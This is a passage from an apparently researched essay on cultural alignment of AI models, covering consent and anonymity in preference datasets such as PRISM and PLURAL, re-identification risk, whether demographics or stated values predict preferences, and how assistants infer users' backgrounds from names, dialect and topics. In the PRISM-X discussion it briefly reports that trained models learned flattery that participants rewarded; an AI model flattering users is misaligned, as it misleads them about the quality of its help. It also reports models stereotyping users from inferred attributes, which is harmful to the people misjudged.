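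CuRe better covers what happens after the survey. In the consent form, the researchers list the personal details they collect, explain that they will publish the data to other researchers, and give two ways to withdraw, one through Prolific's anonymous messages. They also sensibly tell anyone who is unsure to answer "No".

If a participant withdraws, the researchers will delete her data from their own server, but they warn that "we cannot guarantee this data will not continue to exist elsewhere online". This is accurate, since they can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded, and removing its influence from a model trained on it is harder still. So the right to withdraw weakens once the data is published. A participant who withdraws before then can have everything deleted, but a year later she may get only one copy of many deleted. The form gives no publication date, so participants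 can't tell whether withdrawing would still delete everything. The researchers could have fixed this easily by waiting, say, two months before publishing the data and telling participants when full deletion would stop being possible.

The form's claim about anonymity is less accurate. It states that "we do not collect any identifiable information", but the details it lists include a participant ID. The data are therefore pseudonymous, meaning that a code replaces the name but someone can still trace a record back to a person. The researchers need some identifier of this kind to honour the offer of withdrawal, because they can't delete a person's answers without knowing which ones are hers.

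The list of details is also incomplete. The survey asks whether people identify with their country's culture, and has them explain in writing why an image is or isn't offensive. Rege and colleagues reproduce some of these comments in their paper. None of this is alarming, and participants could see each question before answering it. Language is a more practical worry, because the form asks people to agree only if they fully understand it, but the survey was available only in English and its participants came from 64 countries.

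Finally, the form describes what Rege and colleagues will do with the data, but puts no limits on other researchers who receive it. PRISM shows how varied later uses can be. Yao and colleagues had a model sort PRISM participants' written feedback by the reasons they gave for their choices, and found that only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's prompts and replies in an experiment on training methods, but replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge. Both are legitimate research, and most participants would probably not object, but they had no practical way to do so because researchers don't have to ask participants again once a dataset is public.

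### Does agreeing to a survey cover alignment?

Researchers can avoid recruiting participants by starting from answers that people gave for another purpose. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The 2017–2022 round has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The choice was partly motivated by PRISM's lean towards the West. More than 65% of PRISM's participants are white, and over 40% are from Britain or the United States.

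PLURAL selects 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and turns their answers into preference data one person at a time. A language model receives a respondent's demographic profile and her answers to a group of related questions, such as how much family, work and leisure matter to her. It then generates five situations in which she might ask an AI for advice and, for each, writes one reply that fits her answers and another that goes against them. A further step expands both into chatbot-style replies. The dataset has roughly 500,000 of these examples, more than 200 for every respondent.

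Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. Each version's error against its country's profile in an independent study of culture was between 15.7% and 27.7% lower than the untrained model's. In a matched test for India, examples built on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for examples built on invented personas, so the real respondents contributed something that the invented personas lacked.

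The paper's ethics statement doesn't mention whether those respondents consented to this use. It notes that an ethics board approved a separate test in which paid evaluators compared the models' answers. It also explains that the dataset reproduces respondents' values, even controversial ones, such as the view that men have more right to a job than women.

There is a reasonable case that the original consent is enough. People who take academic surveys are normally told that researchers will analyse their answers, and they know they are helping to describe their society's values. PLURAL uses the answers for a similar purpose. It also includes people whom online recruitment misses. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on Prolific, but the survey had representative samples from both countries. Requiring new consent from everyone would probably limit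 the dataset to those who were easiest to contact again, and this selection bias would undo much of the survey's value.

On the other hand, describing a society is different from shaping the advice its members get from an AI. A woman who tells an interviewer that children should learn obedience has not agreed that a chatbot should urge other parents to demand it. Yet PLURAL instructs the model to take sides and argue strongly for the position it draws from her answers. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this gap by keeping only questions about how people ought to live and dropping those about personal practices, such as attending religious services, but people who answer the remaining questions still haven't given an opinion about what an AI should tell others.

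Rewriting the answers as fictional dilemmas doesn't make them anonymous either. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the rewritten examples, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test shows that much of the information about respondents survives the rewriting, but it doesn't show that anyone could be identified, because it predicted only their country.

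The objection is stronger for PLURAL than for studies that only compare a model with national averages, because PLURAL puts individual respondents' answers into training data and gives researchers their demographic profiles. For future rounds, the survey organisations could add a sentence about AI training to what interviewers read out. For answers they already hold, a public notice and a way to object would be a reasonable compromise, although few respondents would see the notice.

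### When a few facts point to one person

Most of these collections rely on removing names to protect participants. Whether that works depends on how many other facts remain. Suppose a project uses five age bands, two genders, six ethnicities, six religions, ten regions and four levels of education. The number of possible combinations is

5 × 2 × 6 × 6 × 10 × 4 = 14,400

If 3,000 people take part in one country, there are on average 3,000 / 14,400 ≈ 0.2 participants for each combination. Most combinations are empty, and a participant is often the only one with hers. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that none of the other 2,999 participants matched a particular person would be (1 − 1/14,400)^2,999, or about 81%. Real populations are uneven, so a young woman from the largest ethnic and religious group in the capital probably shares her combination with other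 participants, while someone from a small minority is especially likely to have a unique one.

Being the only person in a dataset with a particular combination of age, gender, region, education, religion and ethnicity does not by itself reveal who someone is. In a country of 50 million adults, each combination describes about 3,500 people on average, and a stranger can't tell which of them took part. But a colleague or relative who knows that someone took part probably knows all six facts and can use them to find that person's record. Strangers also pose a risk to people from very small groups. If a religious minority has 2,000 adults who share one ethnicity, only about five of them on average fit each combination of age, gender, region and education.

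Anyone who finds the record learns far more than the six facts. The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, and a Re3Culture record can include a person's own priorities on family, religion or politics.

The Malaysian study had only 20 participants, so several groups contained just one person. One participant was aged 55 to 64, one was 65 or older, and the Bajau, Kadazan-Dusun, Kayan and Melanau peoples had one participant each. Chua and colleagues publish separate counts for each attribute, so readers can't see the oldest participant's religion or home state. If they published one row per person instead, anyone who knew that participant could use her age band alone to find all her ratings and written reasons.

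Even a large sample can include few observations of a specific group. HUMAINE has more than a thousand times as many participants, yet its analysis of Black supporters of the party Reform UK rests on only 26 observations. Adding a third attribute, such as age, would divide them further.

### Coarser records and restricted access

Coarsening means replacing detailed categories with broader ones before publication. If the imaginary project reduced its categories to three age bands, two genders, three ethnicities, three religions, four regions and two levels of education, there would be 432 combinations, with an average of about seven participants in each. If participants were equally likely to fall into any combination, only about three of the 3,000 would be the only person in theirs. A stricter version, k-anonymity, requires every combination in the published file to contain a minimum number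 of people, such as five, so smaller groups are removed or merged.

Merging groups prevents researchers from seeing differences within them. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Without region and ethnicity, the data would show a nearly even split but not these differences. Coarsening also affects the smallest groups most. Merging the four indigenous participants into "Other" would protect them, but it would also erase the identities that the study had sought out.

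Broad demographic categories are sometimes enough. Petrova and colleagues used just three age bands and still found that one Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Agarwal and colleagues chose their respondents by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes only 24 combinations. They kept the groups broad because finer divisions would have left too few people in each, but broad groups are also better for privacy.

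Researchers can also collect an attribute without publishing it. A team may need to know participants' religion to recruit a balanced sample, but it can then release their choices without that column. Other researchers then can't check the balance or study religious differences. Removing the column also doesn't stop free text from identifying people. A participant who mentions her village and job in a message can be identified from it, so someone has to read and edit the text or leave it out.

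Under restricted access, the research team keeps the detailed records and lets approved researchers use them, usually under a contract that forbids trying to identify anyone. Under a stricter arrangement, the files stay on the team's computers and outsiders can only run analyses there. Restricted access preserves the detail that coarsening destroys. It also makes withdrawal more effective, because the team knows who holds copies and can require them to delete a record. The surviving copies that CuRe's form warns about result largely from open publication.

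Restricting access to a dataset makes research slower and less open. Someone has to review applications and enforce the contracts for as long as the data exist, and a project whose funding has ended may have nobody to do it. Applicants without the backing of a well-known university may find it harder to get approval, and they may include researchers from the communities that the data describe. Yao and colleagues could reanalyse PRISM, and Agarwal and colleagues could test their method against Community Alignment, because both datasets were open to anyone. A team can keep some of the benefit of open access by publishing a less detailed version for everyone and requiring approval to use the detailed one, provided that it explains both versions to participants before they agree.

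## Does alignment need demographic data, or would stated values do?

Coarsening and restricted access protect details that a project has already collected, while data minimisation means collecting only what the project's purpose requires. It is a legal principle in the EU, but developers elsewhere also have reason to follow it, because collecting less data limits what a leak can expose.

To decide whether to ask for a label such as religion or ethnicity, a developer needs to know how much the label improves a model's predictions of what a person wants. If the gain is tiny, or if a less intrusive question would improve the predictions as much, there is little reason to ask for the label.

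### How much a label adds

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured this gain on existing datasets in which each person had made several judgments. They trained a language model to predict a person's answers given no information about her, all her recorded demographics, or a value profile. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the profile from some of her other answers. The predicting model was tested only on people who were not in its training data.

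The researchers scored predictions with −log P, the same penalty that reward models use, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. The information in a label is the amount by which it lowers the average penalty:

information = average of −log P without the label − average of −log P with the label

On OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, the average penalty was 0.987 nats without any personal information and 0.859 nats with eleven demographic attributes, a difference of 0.128 nats. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer rose from about 37% to 42%.

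| Information carried, in nats | All demographics | Value profile | Both | Up to 32 of the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA: American survey questions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Kumar dataset: is this comment hateful? | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| DICES: is this chatbot conversation toxic? | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.105 (up to 16 answers) |

For hateful comments and toxic conversations, demographics were almost useless, while value profiles carried at least twenty times as much information. Demographics were more useful for OpinionQA, but mainly because they included political ideology, which alone carried 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race, 0.002 for sex and nothing measurable for region. Someone who calls herself conservative is describing her values more than her background. A developer who wants to predict political opinions therefore gains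 a lot by asking about politics and very little by asking about race or sex. However, political ideology is also sensitive information, so collecting it raises privacy concerns.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, reached a similar result with 2,614 people who had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from their age, gender, race and education. These details improved predictions when the model had already seen other ratings by the same person, though an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. The details barely helped with people whose ratings the model had never seen.

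The four attributes improved predictions mainly for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the model was using the combination to identify individuals. A project that removes names to protect privacy is trying to prevent this kind of identification.

### Where cultural background changes the answer

The best evidence for collecting background data comes from tests of what people consider harmful. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported the demographics of raters (the people judging the content) and linked each rater to a country. They found only eight. They assigned raters to cultural zones, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe, on the map of traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values that Tao and colleagues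 also used.

They then fitted a statistical model that separates how harmful an item seems in general from how strict each rater is. Adding the cultural zone improved the model in six of the eight datasets, even when it already accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect is therefore probably real but small. The zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by 4.64% on average, or by about 2.7% if we exclude one dataset with a reduction of 18.5%.

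Groups can disagree sharply about particular items even when the average effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants of the map and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. One was an angry comment asking how long the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. Roughly 10% of items in most datasets fit this pattern, and a developer whose raters all came from the other quadrants would have passed them as safe.

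The two results are compatible because the statistical model only tests whether raters from one zone are stricter overall. A rater from a traditional society may be no stricter overall and still object to an insult to the Church. Some of the 10% is probably chance, since three ratings were enough for a quadrant to count, and a stricter threshold lowers the figure to about 3%. But the misses were unevenly spread. In the two datasets that covered all four quadrants and had enough items to compare, about 60% of the flagged items were items that only raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries would probably consider unsafe.

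### Sending users to different parts of a model

In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use demographics more directly. They argue that a model trained on conflicting values learns a bland average that suits nobody, and they try to prevent this by giving different groups different parts of the model. They leave the original model unchanged and add eight sets of small adjustments. A separate model turns a demographic description, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", into a list of numbers. A router uses those numbers and the user's text to choose which two sets to activate. During training, data from people with opposing views therefore tends to change different sets instead of cancelling out.

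The version built on Qwen3-8B correctly predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey 50.64% of the time, compared with 47.08% without demographic routing. The version without routing still seems to have had the description of the person in its instructions, so the 3.56-point difference measures the benefit of routing by demographics rather than the whole benefit of having them. With all routing and demographic descriptions removed, accuracy fell to 32.15%.

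These gains show that labels are much better than nothing when a model must guess a stranger's survey answers. They don't show that labels are better than asking people about their values, because the model never received anything the person had said about hers. Sun and colleagues also compared replies to users' messages from PRISM. Their best system beat the original model 76.8% of the time, but GPT-4o, not the participants, judged the replies. They acknowledge that real profiles may be incomplete, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons. One remedy they propose is to infer demographics implicitly, which would remove the user's choice about disclosing them.

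### When an average stands in for a person

The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about one of its members. Suppose five people in each of two countries rate, from 0 to 10, how much their parents' wishes should count when they choose a career.

| | Five people's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 5, 7, 7, 9 | 6 |
| Country B | 1, 3, 3, 5, 8 | 4 |

People in country A give parents more weight on average, but nobody there gave the average answer of 6. If one person is drawn from each country, the person from country B gives parents more weight in 7 of the 25 possible pairs. Without country labels, a model's best guess is 5 for everyone, with an average squared error of 6.6. With them, its best guesses are 6 for country A and 4 for country B, and the error falls to 5.6, a reduction of 15%. An assistant that treats the first person in country A as a typical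 citizen will still advise her to respect her parents' wishes, even though she gives them almost no weight.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) tested seven models for this problem. Each model answered 55 World Values Survey questions for each of 1,000 survey respondents. The models did this under three conditions: with no information about the respondent; with a profile listing the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status; and with a conversation about careers or investments that AI models had written to fit the profile.

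They measured how closely the model's answers correlated with the respondent's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer than the respondent's to the middle of the respondent's demographic group. Another real person's answers from the same group would be closer about 50% of the time.

| | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Nearer the group's middle, profile | Nearer the group's middle, conversation |
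|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, but those five also gave answers closer to the group's middle than real people's answers are. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. That is a little harsh, because anyone who knows only a person's group should guess near its middle, just as 6 is a good guess for anyone in country A. The harm comes when an assistant treats the guess as something the user said. This defence doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-7B, because the profile pulled its answers towards the group and made them less accurate.

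Conversations reduced the pull toward the stereotype in all seven models, so Zhong and colleagues suggest that assistants should remember past conversations rather than demographic labels. But in their own results, GPT-5.1 matched respondents less well with a conversation than with no information at all, which makes this advice less convincing. Its answers had moved away from the stereotype without moving closer to the person. Conversations about careers and investments may reveal little about someone's values. In a check on 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models also moved away from the group's middle, but the check did not measure whether they had moved closer to the user.

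### Following a culture or following a person

Even a model that predicts a culture's norms perfectly may not predict what an individual member of that culture wants. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a person's preference conflicts with a norm, such as a dinner in India where guests should wait for the host but one guest would rather eat while the food is hot. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such scenarios and what society would consider appropriate.

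Participants in Brazil and India were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought society would approve of. The reverse was true in the United States and South Africa, and in the United Kingdom the two answers were close. The gaps were modest overall. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country. People may see foreign customs as simple rules and their own as negotiable. If so, a model that confidently states a country's norm will convince outsiders more than the people it is supposed to represent.

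Giving models demographic data did not reliably bring their choices closer to people's. Borah and colleagues told six models each participant's country, age and gender, and compared how often models and people chose the personal preference. The average gap fell from 18.8 to 14.6 percentage points for Qwen but rose from 9.2 to 12.8 for DeepSeek.

The country where the scenario took place was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the norm, while age and gender made no significant difference. This helps with data minimisation because the location is part of the situation, not the user's identity. An assistant advising a dinner guest needs to know that the dinner is in India, which she will probably mention anyway, but not what her ethnicity is.

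### Would stated values do better?

The value profiles that predicted so well were Gemini's guesses from people's past answers, not values people had stated themselves. Sorensen and colleagues write that it may be better for people to create their own profiles, so that they can choose what to reveal, but did not test how much information those profiles would carry.

Evidence on what people say about themselves is less encouraging. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, who rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on before chatting with 21 models and scoring their replies. Participants who valued a quality tended to prefer models that other people considered strong on it, but their stated priorities did not predict how much they cared about a concrete feature such as length. Specific requests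 were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less credit to long ones.

When Chen and colleagues tried to predict participants' choices, personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved it by 1.11 points. Participants typically had only six conversations, so a longer history might help more. The priorities in the study also concerned the qualities of an AI's replies rather than religion or family duty. Still, Yao and colleagues' value questionnaires were similarly weak guides to concrete priorities.

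Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, came closest to testing personalisation in use. Two years after PRISM, they invited its participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries chatted with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second received a written description of the participant. The third had learned from the pooled preferences of everyone in PRISM, and the fourth had also learned from the participant's own choices.

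Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but training on a person's own choices added very little to training on everyone's. Adding a summary of the person's preferences to the demographics in the written descriptions also made little difference. In a survey, participants were more favourable towards systems that ask for their preferences than towards those that infer them from demographics or chat history.

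For most users, then, a developer may get most of the benefit from varied training data, without keeping a record of each one. But PRISM over-represents Western participants, and a small average gain can hide a larger one for people whose wishes differ from the majority's, whom cultural alignment is supposed to help. Participants also rewarded flattery, which both trained models had learned to provide, so their preference does not prove that the replies were better for them.

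Shared value profiles are a possible compromise between a full profile and no profile. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups, each with its own shared profile. On OpinionQA and DICES, these eight profiles predicted answers about as well as individual ones, although on hateful comments they carried only 0.036 nats of information, compared with 0.060 for individual profiles. A developer could show users eight short descriptions and let them choose one or none. The assistant would then store a single choice instead of a detailed profile. In the study, an algorithm assigned people to groups using their past answers, so nobody yet knows whether people would choose the same groups for themselves.

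Replacing demographics with values doesn't automatically protect privacy. When the researchers grouped OpinionQA respondents by value profile, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, even though the profile writer had not seen anyone's ideology. A leaked profile could therefore expose someone's politics much as a party label would. The advantage of a profile is that the user can read it and object. Changes to its text also affect predictions in understandable ways. When Gemini was shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

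Adding stated values to a demographic profile may make stereotyping worse. When Zhong and colleagues added value statements from the survey to the profiles they gave GPT-5.1, the share of respondents for whom its answers were nearer the group's middle rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This result is tentative because they tested only one model this way and the value statements were correlated with demographics.

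### Which attributes are worth asking for?

Demographic labels are a poor guide to what an individual user wants, but developers need them to check which groups a model serves badly. The evidence looks contradictory only if these two uses are treated as one.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of a model's users, and the model satisfies 55% of that group but 92% of everyone else. Overall satisfaction is still 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 55% ≈ 90%, so the developer would find the failure only by comparing groups. This comparison avoids the ecological fallacy because the developer wants to know the group's average and draws no conclusion about any particular member. Sorensen and colleagues favour values for prediction but say that demographics remain important for finding unequal treatment.

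This purpose requires far less data than personalisation does. To estimate the 55% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 380 randomly chosen members of the group. They can be paid participants who have agreed to give their details for the test. The developer does not need to label every account or link participants' details to their accounts.

| Attribute | To check whom a model fails | To decide what to tell a user |
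|---|---|---|
| Country | Ask test participants where they have lived longest or were born | Ask where the situation takes place, if it matters |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | Ask test participants, using broad categories where possible | Don't ask by default |
| Religion and politics | Ask when the test covers topics on which they are likely to matter | Use only what the user offers for the request |
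| Cultural identity and values | Let test participants describe their own | Offer an optional description that the user can edit |
| Concrete preferences, such as length | Rarely needed | Ask, or follow the user's requests |

Saakyan and colleagues recommend asking for country of longest residence or birth when participants haven't described their own culture or values. Nationality is less reliable, partly because people with several may report the one that earns the highest pay on a crowdworking platform. Asking about religion calls for more caution. The importance people gave to religion was the most informative single attribute for hateful comments, but it still carried very little information (0.010 nats). Researchers can justify asking about religion when they test replies about blasphemy or fasting, but not when they test coding help.

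An assistant that follows the right-hand column can still use personal facts. The user who wants dinner ideas for Ramadan has made her religion relevant, but her request gives the assistant no reason to ask about her ethnicity or to assume that she shares the average Muslim's views on marriage.

Developers could reduce collection further by sending only contested items to a culturally varied group of raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to distinguish contested items from ones that every quadrant considered safe. It scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but flagging every item would have scored about 0.67. The models they tested as substitutes for raters did not reliably reproduce the judgments of different quadrants, so for now developers still have to ask people.

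## What do AI assistants infer about a user's culture without asking?

An AI assistant may tailor its answers to a user's apparent religion or ethnicity even if its developer never asks about either. It may infer them from her name, her dialect or a question she asked about a festival. She did not offer these details as statements about her culture, so agreeing or refusing to answer questions about her background has no effect on them.

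### How an unstated background affects an answer

A language model writes a reply step by step, giving every possible next word a probability based on all the text before it, including any stored note of the user's name. In the training text, the name Takashi appears near Japanese places and dishes more often than Carlos does, so when a user called Takashi asks for dinner ideas, "miso" becomes a little more probable. The user's dialect, language and topics affect the probabilities in the same way. This effect can arise without anyone designing it, and the model may never form anything like a judgment that the user is Japanese.

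*IP-Dialog* (2025), a test for chatbots, defines implicit personalisation as inferring a relevant attribute of the user from past conversations and then using it to shape the reply. This definition fits a system built to personalise, but it wrongly implies that a changed answer always depends on a guess about the user. Three claims need separate evidence: that a model can infer an attribute, that a cue changes its answer, and that the change harms the user.

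### Can a model guess someone's background?

Early evidence comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on public posts from 520 Reddit profiles. The researchers read the profiles and labelled eight attributes, including location, place of birth, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of their labels. In one example, GPT-4 concludes that a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. After commercial software anonymised the posts, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% but was still 55%. However, the labels were the researchers' own readings of the posts, and they kept only those they felt fairly sure of. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer what a careful reader could, at far lower cost.

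Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a better test because participants reported their own personal details. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to guess personal details from the rest. On a weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

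The score for country is probably high partly because the filter did not target places, so a mention of Lagos or a price in rupees could have stayed in. The score for religion, 0.71 for 212 of the Indian volunteers, is harder to judge. If about 80% of that group was Hindu, as in India as a whole, answering "Hindu" every time would also have scored about 0.71.

The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It recognised only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical skill as a sign of a man or a Westerner, and fluent English as a sign of an American. The model is therefore likely to misidentify a Pakistani woman who programs and writes good English, and only this error keeps her fairly safe from exposure.

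A single conversation reveals much less than a long history, so an assistant with a long memory can infer things that one without memory cannot. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes of PRISM participants from one conversation each. Only for gender and English proficiency did the model do better than a baseline that always chose the most common answer. It scored 68.4 for ethnicity, against 73.2 for the baseline, and 58.8 for religion, against 59.9. In Zaman and Garimella's data, correct guesses of country and gender typically settled within the first 5% of a history, but the histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, so even 5% could mean dozens of messages.

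Guesses about small groups are especially likely to be wrong, even when the cue is strong. Suppose 2% of users belong to a religious minority, and they mention a certain festival ten times as often as other users do. The chance that someone who mentions it belongs to the minority is

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

An assistant that treated everyone who mentioned the festival as a member would be wrong about five times out of six.

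Current assistants will describe a user's values on request. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 15 Japanese people who paid for ChatGPT and had GPT-5.2 profile them from their past chats. GPT-5.2 was instructed to separate facts from inferences and to write "Not applicable" where it could not tell. The "Thinking" version was more cautious about where people came from than about what they believed. It declined to infer place of origin for seven people and gender for six, but it inferred the values and worldview of all 15, including five for whom it reported no stated facts on the subject. Participants rated 72% of all its inferences 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because the sample is tiny and people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves.

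### Does a cue change the answer?

A user's name sometimes changes a model's answers. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving several models a user's first name, chosen from 900 common names from 30 countries, and then asking about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether the first suggestion presumed the culture that the name came from, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time. On average, the share of clothing answers that leaned towards the name's country rose from 0.1% without a name to about 5% with one, and for traditions it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. For some countries, including Japan, Korea and India, the increase was 20 to 35 percentage points.

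Pawar and colleagues found that when several countries share a name, models' answers tended to favour one of them. When the user was called Jun, 19.5% of answers leaned towards Japan, 10.1% towards China and 2.8% towards the Philippines, so a Filipino called Jun was more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones. The researchers also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 55% of Brazilian names, the models listed Brazil but chose another country. All the questions were in English and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current assistants.

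*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues for the same group change the same answers in the same way, as they should if cues only tell a model which group the user belongs to. The study used 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether some treatment was illegal, in cases where race and gender should make no difference. The study signalled that a user was Black in four ways: a first name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation by a Black user, or an explicit label.

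They then measured how closely the resulting changes matched across prompts, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Different lists of names produced nearly identical changes (0.99), and names had similar effects to explicit labels (0.84), but dialect matched the other cues poorly (0.49). In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with one cue and White users with another. In 32% of cases, an auditor who tried only one cue would have found a different direction of bias than most of the other cues showed. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six cues across seven models and found more agreement overall, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusion about bias.

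Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to name the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. The open model OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its average answers by anywhere from -8% to +8%, depending on the task. The simplest explanation is that the wording itself changed the answers, though a model may encode more about a user than its answers to direct questions show.

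The topic of a conversation can strongly affect an assistant's later advice, even if the assistant doesn't guess the user's identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed 250 advice questions after real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment and compared three models' answers. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 depending on the preceding conversation, while the largest significant gap between demographic groups was $571. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while discussing budgets or job hunting lowered it. With Gemma, the salaries recommended to two people from the same demographic group differed on average by $1,494 if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they had not. For two people from different groups, these differences were only $14 and $3 larger, respectively.

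People from different groups choose different topics. In PRISM, younger participants talked more about job searches and Black participants more about religion, so a model that reacts to topics will treat groups slightly differently without identifying anyone. But controlling for topic reduced the measured influence of demographics by only about 14%, so topics explain a small part of the gap between groups.

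Stronger cues have clearer effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five models on pairs of matching scripted dialogues, one neutral and one with a cue in every user turn, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Cues associated with Black users changed every model's recommendations, while cues associated with White users changed none, perhaps because the models' ordinary recommendations already suit a White audience. Real conversations may have produced such small differences between groups because few users supply a cue in every message.

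### When does the change harm the user?

| Study | Could the model infer the attribute? | Did the answer change? | Was the user worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Yes, from public posts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zaman and Garimella | Often, from long histories | Not tested | Not tested, though the errors fell on particular groups |
| Seki | It offered guesses, which users mostly accepted | Not tested | Not tested |
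| Pawar and colleagues | Partly, from names | Yes, strongly for some countries | Not measured |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Rarely, without an explicit label | Yes, in directions that depended on the cue | Some groups got less favourable advice |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Mostly not, from one conversation | Yes, mainly with the topic | Small gaps between groups, large ones between individuals |
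| Yan and colleagues | Not asked directly | Yes, for most cues | Not measured |

The last column is the weakest because none of these researchers tracked what users did with the answers. Whether a changed answer is harmful also depends on the request. As Pawar and colleagues point out, someone called Takashi may welcome a suggestion to make sushi. The same suggestion would be tiresome to a Takashi who grew up in São Paulo and gets it every week. But a name or dialect is not a good reason to change advice about salaries, symptoms or the law.

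AI assistants guess less accurately about people whose tastes don't fit a stereotype. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could work out users' preferences from past conversations. They succeeded 48.9% of the time when the preference matched a common stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. They did worst, at 17.5%, when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's own. An assistant that confuses the two could easily infer that a woman is Muslim because she often asks for halal recipes for her mother-in-law.

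Inferences can also harm people who aren't using the assistant. *Name of Thrones* had models rank students by name and found that East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls, gained status if they had a Western first name. A teacher who asks an assistant for help with marking could pass that bias on to a pupil who hasn't consented.

There is almost no evidence on the lasting effects of inferred attributes. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalisation over time, but it used only attributes that people had stated and told the models not to speculate about other attributes. It names the effect of inferred attributes as an important gap.

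### Four possible rules

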